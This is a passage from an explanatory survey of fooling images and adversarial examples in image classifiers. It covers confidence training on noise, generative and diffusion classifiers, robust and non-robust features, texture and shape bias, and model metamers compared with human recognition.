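Hein and colleagues tried to reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar images without changing its architecture. They filled half of every training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on new noise from 82.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten classes. However, a gradient search that started from the noise still reached 98.5 per cent on average. Like the networks that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images, this one had learned to reject the examples it was shown, but a search could still find other images that it classified with high confidence.

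In a second version of the training, the researchers searched near each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and penalised the network for its confidence on that image. After this training, a longer search within the same limit reached an average confidence of only 11.2 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary network. Accuracy on real photographs did not fall.

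The confidence stays low, which is one of the two acceptable responses that Galloway and colleagues describe. However, the evidence covers only searches that stay within the limit, and the scaled and clipped noise still fooled one of the retrained networks half the time. The training also helped little with real but unfamiliar things, as the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs from a different set of 100 classes stayed at 76 per cent. Even when a network rejects noise, optimising that noise does not necessarily produce a picture of the class.

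### Classifiers that also model the pictures

If the problem is that ordinary training ignores $p(x)$, an obvious fix is a classifier that learns which pictures are probable. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$ for each class, then computes its confidence with Bayes' rule.

This is not enough on its own, because in the two-pixel example a generative classifier that has learned both bell curves perfectly still computes a logit difference of $8x_1$, so the same search fools it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested a generative model that misclassified only 0.88 per cent of ordinary digits, and found that small worst-case changes to the digits raised its error to 97.5 per cent.

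Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, recognised the problem with the comparison and changed the formula for confidence. They added a small constant $\eta$ to the score of each class:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the model's estimate of $\log p(x \mid y)$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor fitted to the data. When a picture is very improbable under every class, $\eta$ is much larger than all the other terms, and the confidence is the same for every class. In the two-pixel example, this returns the confidence for the fooling picture to 50 per cent. To raise the confidence in A, the search has to make the picture probable under A in absolute terms by moving $x_2$ toward 10.

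Their classifier has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. Each autoencoder is a network that learns to generate pictures of its digit from a short code. To classify a picture, the classifier looks for the code with which each autoencoder can best reproduce that picture. The researchers then started from noise and searched for images that each classifier would label as a 1 with at least 90 per cent confidence. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave that confidence to unrecognisable images, while the new classifier was not confident in regions far from real digits. Adding the small constant $\eta$ to ordinary networks did not help. This fits the findings of Hein and colleagues, since a small constant makes no difference when the scores far from the data are large.

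In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier architecture to model $p(x)$, how probable a picture is. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any of the confidences, so ordinary training leaves that amount undetermined. Their joint energy-based model uses it to represent $p(x)$. Each logit then stands for $\log p(x, y)$, the log-probability of the picture and the label together, apart from a constant that is the same for all pictures.

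The model's training combined the usual classification loss with a procedure much like the search that produces fooling images. The procedure changed noise step by step to raise the network's total score over all classes, with a little randomness at each step. Training then adjusted the weights to lower the scores of these synthetic pictures, including any static that had reached a high score, and to raise the scores of real photographs.

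Optimising noise until the model was more than 90 per cent confident that it showed a car produced features of a car and of natural images. An ordinary network with the same architecture was equally confident that shapeless noise was a car. An adversarially trained network produced pictures with some structure, but they did not look realistic.

Bayes' rule does not guarantee this result, because the search raised the confidence, and $p(x)$ cancels out of the confidence in this model too. In the two-pixel example, the ideal joint model has

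$$z_A = -2(x_1 - 1)^2 - 2(x_2 - 10)^2$$

A search that raises this logit moves straight toward (1, 10), the centre of class A, but one that raises the confidence still never changes $x_2$. The improvement in the car pictures therefore probably comes from how the training changed the network's features. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that this training resembles adversarial training, since both repeatedly search for inputs that raise a score and then reduce the effect of those inputs.

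### Do people recognise the results?

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) tested both kinds of model against human judgement. They started from noise and optimised a picture until two classifiers confidently disagreed about it. For example, one might detect a 7 but no 3, and the other a 3 but no 7. A person judging the picture can agree with at most one of them. Each class had its own yes-or-no output, so every classifier could also detect none of the classes.

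When both classifiers had ordinary training, the pictures looked meaningless to people. This was also true of a digit classifier trained mostly on letters, scrambled digits and other images that it had to reject. When one of the two was the generative classifier of Schott and colleagues and the other an ordinary network, people almost always saw the digit that the generative classifier detected, while the ordinary network confidently detected a different one. A picture needed a visible digit to make the generative classifier confident, but changes that left this digit easy to read could make the ordinary network confident of another.

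The researchers also showed hundreds of pictures to people, 30 for digits and 60 for CIFAR-10, and asked them to rate how likely each class was to be present. They then correlated each model's answers with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On the controversial digits, the classifier of Schott and colleagues scored 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a standard convolutional network. On the controversial CIFAR-10 pictures, the joint energy-based model scored 0.35, and an ordinary network with the same architecture scored 0.16.

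The CIFAR-10 scores warrant some caution because the ratings include faint resemblances that people might not have noticed unprompted. After some people in a pilot study rated every synthetic picture as containing nothing, the researchers told participants that every picture held hints of at least one class, and asked them to give at least 25 per cent to any class a picture reminded them of. Two adversarially trained networks also scored about 0.34, not significantly below the joint model, so modelling $p(x)$ is not the only way to bring a classifier closer to human judgement. Across all the pictures, no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did.

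### What modelling the pictures costs

Until diffusion models, generative classifiers worked well only on simple images. Schott and colleagues' method reached just 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can use a class label as a guide. To classify a picture with one, researchers add noise to the picture, let the model remove it under each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reports that such a classifier, trained only on ImageNet, was more accurate than ResNet-50. The table compares it with the other generative approaches. The kernel density estimate, from the study by Golan and colleagues, is a simple generative model that adds up bumps centred on the training pictures.

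| Classifier | Data | Picture optimised from noise | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder per digit | Digits | Usually a recognisable digit | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Kernel density estimate | Digits | Usually recognisable | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Kernel density estimate | CIFAR-10 | Mostly unrecognisable | 38.8 | 93.8 |
| Joint energy-based model | CIFAR-10 | Features of the class appear | 92.9 | 95.8 |
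| Diffusion classifier | ImageNet | No known test | 79.1 | 76.7 |

The kernel density estimate shows that a model of $p(x)$ must also be good. It compares whole pictures pixel by pixel, which works for centred digits, but two photographs of cats may have hardly any pixels in common.

The joint energy-based model loses 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, but about 2.2 of these come from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that Grathwohl and colleagues later found they could have kept. A greater drawback was that training regularly broke down, and they had to restart it with different settings. Another way of generating the synthetic pictures during training made the model's samples look better but lowered accuracy from 92.9 to 91.2 per cent.

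Diffusion classifiers avoid much of the loss in accuracy but need far more computation, because the model has to process the picture several times for each label. Li and colleagues compared generative and ordinary classifiers on Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. On the group of pictures that each method found hardest, their diffusion classifier got 79.4 per cent right and a standard network 32.2 per cent. They argue that a model that has to account for the whole picture can't stop learning after finding one convenient clue. But on a benchmark of online comments, their generative classifier, which used a language model instead of a diffusion model, got 79.8 per cent right on ordinary test data, about 11 points below the standard method.

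Diffusion classifiers also resist small changes to real photographs. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports 75.67 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, nearly five points more than the best adversarially trained networks at the time. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves, for more than 80 per cent of the test pictures, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. That size is small, about one brightness step per pixel value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture.

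Optimised noise starts far from any photograph. A diffusion classifier compares how probable a picture is under each class, so by Bayes' rule it could be nearly certain of one class even when it assigns the picture a very low probability under all of them. It appears that no one has tested whether a search would find such pictures or would have to draw the object first.

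## Are the patterns real features of the class?

A pattern that raises the score for "frog" may occur in real photographs of frogs, too faintly for people to notice, or it may be an accident of one network's weights, unrelated to frogs. Experiments on slightly altered photographs have found both kinds of pattern, depending on the method used to search for the alterations. There is less evidence about pictures optimised from noise. A few tests suggest that these pictures can contain information about the class, but it is unclear how much of a typical fooling image does.

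### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the word "feature" a formal meaning. Suppose there are two classes, and the label $y$ is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For convenience, they shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over real pictures. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

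$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an opponent can make to each picture within a fixed limit $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class.

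*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows how this works when the feature is a weighted sum of pixels. The feature's usefulness under attack equals its usefulness on untouched photographs minus the largest amount by which the allowed change can move it. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.6 on untouched photographs, and the opponent can move one by 0.2 and the other by 1.5. Under attack, their usefulness falls to 0.4 and −0.9. Ordinary training measures only how well the network does on untouched photographs, where the two features are equally good clues, so nothing in it favours the stable one.

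Goh also looked for such features in CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks. He split the photographs into component patterns, from coarse to fine, and found that the fine ones were both less useful and less robust. No single component was both useful and easy to reverse, but the sum of many weak, fragile ones was. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of tiny contributions, except that here each contribution is slightly connected to the class. A feature like this has no distinctive part that a person could point to, which may be why it looks like static.

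### Teaching a new network from mislabelled photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain such features by training a network on photographs in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to alter each training photograph by gradient steps toward a different class. The total change was small, about two brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly, so a person would still see the original object. They gave each altered photograph the label of its new class, trained a network from scratch on these photographs, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

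With the new classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent of the untouched photographs right. Guessing would get 10 per cent right, and a network trained on the original photographs got 95.3 per cent. On a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, the new network got 87.9 per cent right and the ordinary one got 96.6 per cent.

When the new labels are random, the alteration may also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. The network could learn from those faint traces, since the labels are otherwise unrelated to what the photographs show. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that this can happen and point to a second version of the experiment that rules it out. In this version, every class was given the label of the next one on the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer"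 and all the dogs "frogs". A network that learned from the visible animal would then call every untouched cat a deer. But the new network got 43.7 per cent of the untouched CIFAR-10 photographs right, and 64.4 per cent on the restricted ImageNet. Only 16.2 per cent of its CIFAR-10 answers matched the shifted labels, so it had relied more on the alterations than on the animals.

This is stronger evidence than the finding that one picture can fool two networks. Two networks trained on the same photographs might share a flaw, and a picture that exploits it would fool both. Here, the new network has to classify real photographs correctly. If the alterations had been accidents, the network would have learned to rely on something that doesn't predict the class in real photographs, and failed.

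One objection is that the new network may have copied the old one, since the old network determined every alteration. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. They agree that it learns the old network's features, but argue that those features must generalise, because otherwise they would be of no use on new photographs.

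The experiment also addresses a gap in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on this mixture would reverse only the useless part. A network trained with shifted labels would then attach the useful part to the wrong class and do badly on the untouched photographs. The networks in the experiment did well, so they must have learned from something other than such mixtures. Goh considers finding a definition that separates these mixtures from features that are themselves useful and fragile an open problem.

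Other researchers have repeated the result, but its size varied widely. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0 per cent with random labels on CIFAR-10 and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used shifted labels on CIFAR-10 and got 51.5 per cent when the search could change every pixel value slightly, but only 16.8 per cent when it could change a few pixels. On handwritten digits, the same two limits gave 10.3 and 0.7 per cent, so the effect does not appear in every dataset.

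"Useful" here also means useful for sorting pictures into labelled classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from pictures without labels. It found them much less useful there, and so describes them as shortcuts for one way of training. This doesn't undermine the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but it suggests that the features are less general than the shape of an animal.

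### Patterns that teach nothing about the class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build alterations that work on one network and contain nothing of the class. He trained a target network and ten others with the same design but different random starting weights. His search then minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

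where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the target network, $f_i$ the others and $y$ the true class. The first term pushes the target network toward the wrong answer. The second penalises any change that would move the other ten away from the right one, so the search tends to avoid patterns that all the networks have learned.

The search fooled the target network almost every time. Nakkiran then tested the pictures on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search. With a limit on the total size of the change, the new network gave the intended wrong answer for 82.5 per cent of pictures with ordinary alterations and 1.7 per cent of pictures with his. With a limit on the change to each pixel value instead, the rates were 52.1 and 0.8 per cent.

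He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table shows how a new network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs performed on unaltered ones. The middle column gives the percentage of answers that match the true class, and the right-hand column gives the percentage that match the shifted label. An adversarially trained network is trained on worst-case small changes to images so that its answers stay stable under them.

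| How the alterations were made | True class | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7 | 16.2 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 5.8 | 65.5 |
| Nakkiran, ordinary search | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, search that spares the other networks | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the new network learned from the visible objects, so it labelled cats "deer". It learned the wrong names so consistently that its accuracy on the true classes fell well below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The same thing happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network. The alterations were too small to reverse the features that such a network uses, so they added little that a new network could learn from.

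Nakkiran also gave an example that only accidents can explain. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little random noise, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. Black and white are as far apart as two pictures can be, so the data contain no fragile clue. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. After one pass through them, the network was robust. Once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of them, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, could reverse its answer on almost every new picture. Fitting the wrong labels had forced the network to change its answer over very short distances.

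In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so removing the accidental ones would not solve the problem. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why alterations transfer from one network to another, because when he prevented the alterations from transferring, a new network could no longer learn from them.

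### Why a network can have both

In simple networks, one can calculate what an alteration consists of. Kumano and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on pictures that have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. In that case, the change that most efficiently raises the score for a class is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k}{\left\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k \right\rVert}$$

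where $x_k$ are the training pictures, $y_k$ their labels (+1 for the chosen class and −1 for the other), $\lambda_k$ positive weights and $\epsilon$ the size of the change. The alteration is therefore a blend of all the training pictures, with those of the chosen class added and those of the other class subtracted. The blend looks like noise because so many pictures overlap, but it still contains information about the class.

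*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a similar result for any training pictures, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. Its formula adds a remainder to the blend. The blend grows with training time and the number of pixels, while the remainder stays roughly the same size, so longer training and larger pictures make the alteration more informative. The proofs do not cover the deep networks that people use for photographs, but they show how a pattern can look random and still come from the data.

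Accidental patterns have other causes, such as the wrong labels in Nakkiran's example. Training tests a network only on the training pictures, and two networks can agree on all of those but differ in the space between those pictures. A search against one network can find these differences if they are the quickest way to raise the score.

To measure how often an alteration works only on the network under attack, Crawford and colleagues trained four further copies of a CIFAR-10 network and checked how much each successful alteration changed the copies' answers. They scaled the result so that 1 is the typical difference between two real photographs of the classes concerned. A score below 0.1 means the alteration hardly affected the other networks, so it probably relied on a quirk of the one under attack.

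When the search could change each pixel value by only one brightness step, 64.3 per cent of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at three steps, 14.5 per cent at five and 0.2 per cent at eight. Accidents can therefore arise without a special search like Nakkiran's. When only small changes are allowed, they are often the easiest way to change an answer. Features that several networks share require larger changes, but they soon dominate once the search can make them.

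Accidents are also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to altered photographs. Photographs with ordinary alterations, limited to 16 brightness steps, kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time. Those altered by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and the network returned to the right answer in 85.7 per cent of cases. A training method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights cut the share of accidents at one brightness step from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. Manipulating the shared features did not require a larger change after this training, which suggests that the network has two separate weaknesses.

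*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. As evidence, it shows that alterations made against robust classifiers can transfer better to ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues found something similar when they made training pictures that should have contained only the features of an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on these pictures still used non-robust features. A pattern that looks meaningless may therefore be a fragment of something recognisable rather than a completely different signal.

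### From photographs to noise

All of these experiments altered photographs slightly, so their results may not apply to pictures grown from noise. A search from noise usually changes pixels by far more than eight brightness steps. If the trend that Crawford and colleagues found continued for these larger changes, the search would mostly find features that networks share. But the search also takes place far from any photograph, where training has placed few constraints on the network, so it may find features peculiar to that network. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved are consistent with a mixture of both kinds of feature, since a second network often gave them the same label but seldom with the same confidence.

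Kumano and colleagues started with arrays of random pixel values, altered each one slightly toward a randomly chosen class, and trained a new network only on the results. On artificial data with 10,000 pixel values per picture, the network learned to separate two classes with 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent after training on unaltered noise. On real data, it got between 27.9 and 33.2 per cent of handwritten digits right, depending on the limit on the alteration, and between 26.2 and 30.2 per cent of pictures of clothing. Guessing would get 10 per cent in both cases. On CIFAR-10 photographs it did no better than guessing.

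The altered noise may still have held information about the classes, despite the CIFAR-10 result. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to the difference between static and photographs, since a network trained only on static may learn to detect faint patterns there but fail to find them in a photograph. They also kept their alterations within a limit, whereas the search for a fooling image continues until the classifier's confidence is high.

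An appendix to the study by Ilyas and colleagues describes an experiment closer to a full search from noise. They changed random noise over 10,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity as a chosen CIFAR-10 photograph in the last layer before the logits, then gave it the photograph's label. The resulting pictures did not resemble the photographs, yet a new network trained on them classified 45.6 per cent of unmodified photographs correctly. When the search started from an unrelated photograph instead of noise, the figure was 87.7 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues suspect that the pictures made from noise were too unlike photographs for everything learned from them to carry over to photographs.

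This result shows that an unrecognisable picture optimised from noise can teach a network something true about a class, but it may not extend to every fooling image. The search had to match many separate measurements of the network's activity on a photograph of a real frog, whereas a search for the class "frog" can raise a single score in any way that works. Researchers have also trained networks on pictures synthesised for a class, but mostly with image priors, which add their own information.

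The dotted pictures that Gupta and colleagues consider essentially empty may still carry information that people can't see. When Kumano and colleagues altered only a few pixels of each CIFAR-10 photograph and used random labels, a new network trained on the results still classified 54.9 per cent of untouched photographs correctly. With shifted labels, the figure was the 16.8 per cent mentioned above, so some of the 54.9 per cent may come from the loophole in the random version. A clearer test would be to train a new network on thousands of dotted pictures like Gupta's and then show it photographs, but no such result appears to have been published.

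### Can people guess the machine's label?

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Each pattern came with two labels, the one the network had given it and another picked at random from the rest of the set, and participants guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance overall.

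A random alternative label makes the choice fairly easy. Someone who sees red stitching on white can choose "baseball" over an unrelated label without thinking that the picture looks like a baseball. Zhou and Firestone therefore made the task harder. When the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, 91 per cent of participants still chose the top-ranked one more often than chance. People also did better than chance when they had to choose from all 48 labels, and when the pictures looked like television static and the labels were digits.

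Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than the original figures suggest, and that it depended on the choice of pictures and alternative labels. For some well-known ways of making fooling images, they found no agreement. Part of the difference arises because the original figures count the people who beat chance rather than the answers they got right. With 48 labels, blind guessing gets one picture in 48 right on average, so someone can beat chance and still be wrong about nearly all of them.

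The two studies are compatible if people can use a visible colour or texture to rule out unsuitable labels but can't name the class from the picture alone. This also fits the pilot study by Golan and colleagues, in which some people rated every synthetic picture as containing nothing. But human guesses can't settle whether a pattern is a real feature, because the alterations that taught networks to recognise photographs were practically invisible to people.

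### Patches, textures and small sets of pixels

If a classifier can label real photographs well from small fragments alone, it is less surprising that a search for a high score produces fragments.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that computes a score for every class from each small square patch of a picture separately, then averages the scores over all the patches. It can't use the overall arrangement of the picture, so moving the patches around would not change the result. The table shows how often the right class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers, for pictures 224 pixels wide.

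| Width of each patch | Right class among the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0 |
| 17 pixels | 80.5 |
| 33 pixels | 87.6 |

With patches 17 pixels wide, the classifier was about as accurate as AlexNet. Small patches therefore contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. A classifier like this averages the evidence from all its patches, so repetition raises the score, because each extra fox ear replaces a patch with less evidence for "fox". Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect in AlexNet, whose confidence fell when they removed repeated elements.

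Brendel and Bethge forced their network to ignore arrangement, so the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary networks do. They also tested VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, on photographs whose layout they had scrambled while keeping the textures. The share of photographs with the right class among its top five answers fell only from about 90 to about 79 per cent. So VGG-16 used something that the scrambling destroyed, but didn't need it for most photographs.

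In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 about 22 per cent. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and its share of shape answers rose to about 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from what the network could learn from ordinary photographs, not from its design alone.

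Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, dispute the interpretation, arguing that a forced choice between conflicting clues doesn't measure how much a network relies on either. When they removed shape, texture and colour one at a time, they found that convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. Reliance on local shape would explain the ears and stitching in fooling images better than reliance on texture would. It also agrees with the earlier finding that these networks can classify many images without using the arrangement of the whole object.

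Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident. They masked the pixels that mattered least. On CIFAR-10, networks still made confident predictions with 95 per cent of the picture masked, which leaves about 51 of the 1,024 pixels. People could not make out the object in what remained.

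A masked photograph is an unusual input, so this confidence could have been an accident. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only such pixel subsets, and the networks reached high accuracy on subsets of new photographs. The researchers concluded that the patterns are valid statistical regularities of the dataset, even though they make no sense to people. In ImageNet, pixels near the border could be enough for a confident classification, which suggests that the network was using the background. The pixels in these subsets come unaltered from real photographs, unlike those in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

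Some newer models rely on shape much more. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that its largest model chose the shape in 87 per cent of cases on the test with conflicting clues. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports 99 per cent for a classifier built from Imagen, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. Both figures are far above ResNet-50's 22 per cent, and the second is slightly above the human figure.

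A preference for shape on this test doesn't guarantee that a search from noise will produce a shape. The test measures which of two strong clues the network follows, while a search can use any pattern that raises the score, including patterns that never appear in the test. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers More Like Human Vision?* that vision transformers tend to choose shape more often than convolutional networks do. But the raw-pixel search easily fooled the vision transformer that Gupta and colleagues tested.

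## Does matching the network's internal activity restore the object?

A search for a high class score can stop at any pattern that raises that one number. Reproducing the whole pattern of activity that a real photograph produces inside the network is much harder, because the search has to match thousands of numbers at once. In ordinary networks, the object reappears when the search matches an early layer, but people usually can't recognise the result of matching a late one.

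Researchers call a picture matched in this way a model metamer. The word comes from colour vision research, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they excite each of the eye's three types of colour sensor by the same amount. Likewise, a model metamer and the photograph it was matched to have different pixels but produce nearly the same activity at a chosen layer of a network.

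### Copying a photograph's activity

The main study of model metamers comes from Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity $A$ at one layer. They then started from white noise, with pixel values scattered closely around mid-grey, and changed the pixels by gradient steps to minimise the normalised distance

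$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A'$ is the activity that the changing picture produces. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and a value of 0.1 means that the remaining difference is a tenth of the size of the photograph's own activity. Each search took 24,000 steps with the network's weights frozen. The researchers left out any image prior, since a prior could make a picture recognisable even if the network's activity did not require it.

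The match is never exact, so each metamer had to pass two checks. First, the network's activity for the metamer and the photograph had to be more similar than for any of a million random pairs of training images, on all three measures of similarity used. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the photograph, out of 16 broad categories. The second check matters because later layers could amplify a small remaining difference in activity.

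Late layers leave the search so much freedom because they produce far fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values. A picture for ResNet-50 has 150,528 pixel values. One of the network's middle layers produces 200,704 numbers, but a layer near the end produces 25,088 and the last layer before the logits only 2,048. Matching 2,048 numbers leaves at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change to the picture has practically no effect on those numbers. We can't tell from this count whether people would notice such changes, so Feather and colleagues had to test that.

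### What people recognised

The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and airplane. A participant saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. No one saw more than one version of the same photograph. The analysis included 270 people across 12 online experiments with images, usually a little over 20 per experiment.

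The first experiment tested five standard ImageNet networks on 22 people. Metamers from the earliest layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition declined with each later layer and fell close to chance at the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like static. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as they classified the photographs. The researchers found no reliable pattern in people's answers for the late layers, so participants weren't consistently mistaking the pictures for something else. Failures in the search for matching images don't explain the decline either, because the late-layer matches were generally good and small differences in their quality did not predict which metamers people recognised.

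Several plausible remedies made little difference. In a second experiment, with 21 people, recognition declined in the same way for five networks trained on larger datasets. The same happened in experiments with four self-supervised networks, which were trained to produce similar activity for different crops of the same image. Some of these had more recognisable metamers at middle layers, but recognition still fell almost to the level of guessing by the end of the network. Two networks trained on repainted photographs to make them rely more on shape did no better than ordinary ones. This supports the earlier doubt that a preference for shape would be enough to make a search from noise produce shapes.

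The result also holds for speech. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognise words, and asked 20 people to identify the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers matched at the late layers, which sounded like noise.

### What an unrecognisable match reveals

In these networks, each layer computes its output only from what earlier layers pass on. (Where a network has parallel branches, the researchers matched the activity only at points where all the branches meet.) If a photograph of a dog and a patch of static produce the same activity at one layer, every later layer also produces the same activity for both, so the network is invariant to the difference between them.

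Recognition requires some invariance, since a classifier has to give the same answer wherever the dog is standing. People share that invariance, but they don't see a dog in static. An unrecognisable metamer therefore means that, by the matched layer, the network has discarded something people need to recognise the object. Comparing layers also shows roughly where this happens, which a fooling image made for a single class score can't do.

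A recognisable metamer is much weaker evidence, because a network that copied its input from layer to layer would pass the test without being able to recognise anything. The search also finds only some of the pictures that produce matching activity in a layer. The original photograph is one of those pictures, so an unrecognisable metamer shows that static can produce a match, but not that only static can.

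### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

Sorting photographs into classes might require the invariances that people lack, in which case other networks trained for the same task should have them too and recognise the metamers. Or each network might acquire its own invariances by accident, in which case the metamers should be as unrecognisable to other networks as they are to people.

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Over 219 layers from many networks, the average accuracy of the other networks correlated strongly with human accuracy on the same pictures. Part of this correlation must come from depth alone, because both people and networks recognise early-layer metamers easily and struggle with late-layer ones. But among networks trained differently, the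 kinds whose metamers people recognised better also had metamers that other networks recognised better. The researchers concluded that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks.

The unrecognisable pictures may still contain information about the class. A new network trained only on similar pictures, which Ilyas and colleagues made from noise, could classify many real photographs. A metamer may contain both useful features and patterns that disrupt any network trained only on photographs.

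People might have private quirks as well. Feather and colleagues could not search for human metamers as they did for a network's, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain. They argue that such quirks are avoidable, because some changes to a network's training or design reduce them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, have since found a way to look for human metamers directly. They altered a photograph along directions taken from a network, and used eight participants' answers to find how large a change had to be before each person noticed it. This method covers only images similar to the photograph, so it can't show whether some patch of static would look like a dog to one person and to no one else.

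### How far adversarial training helps

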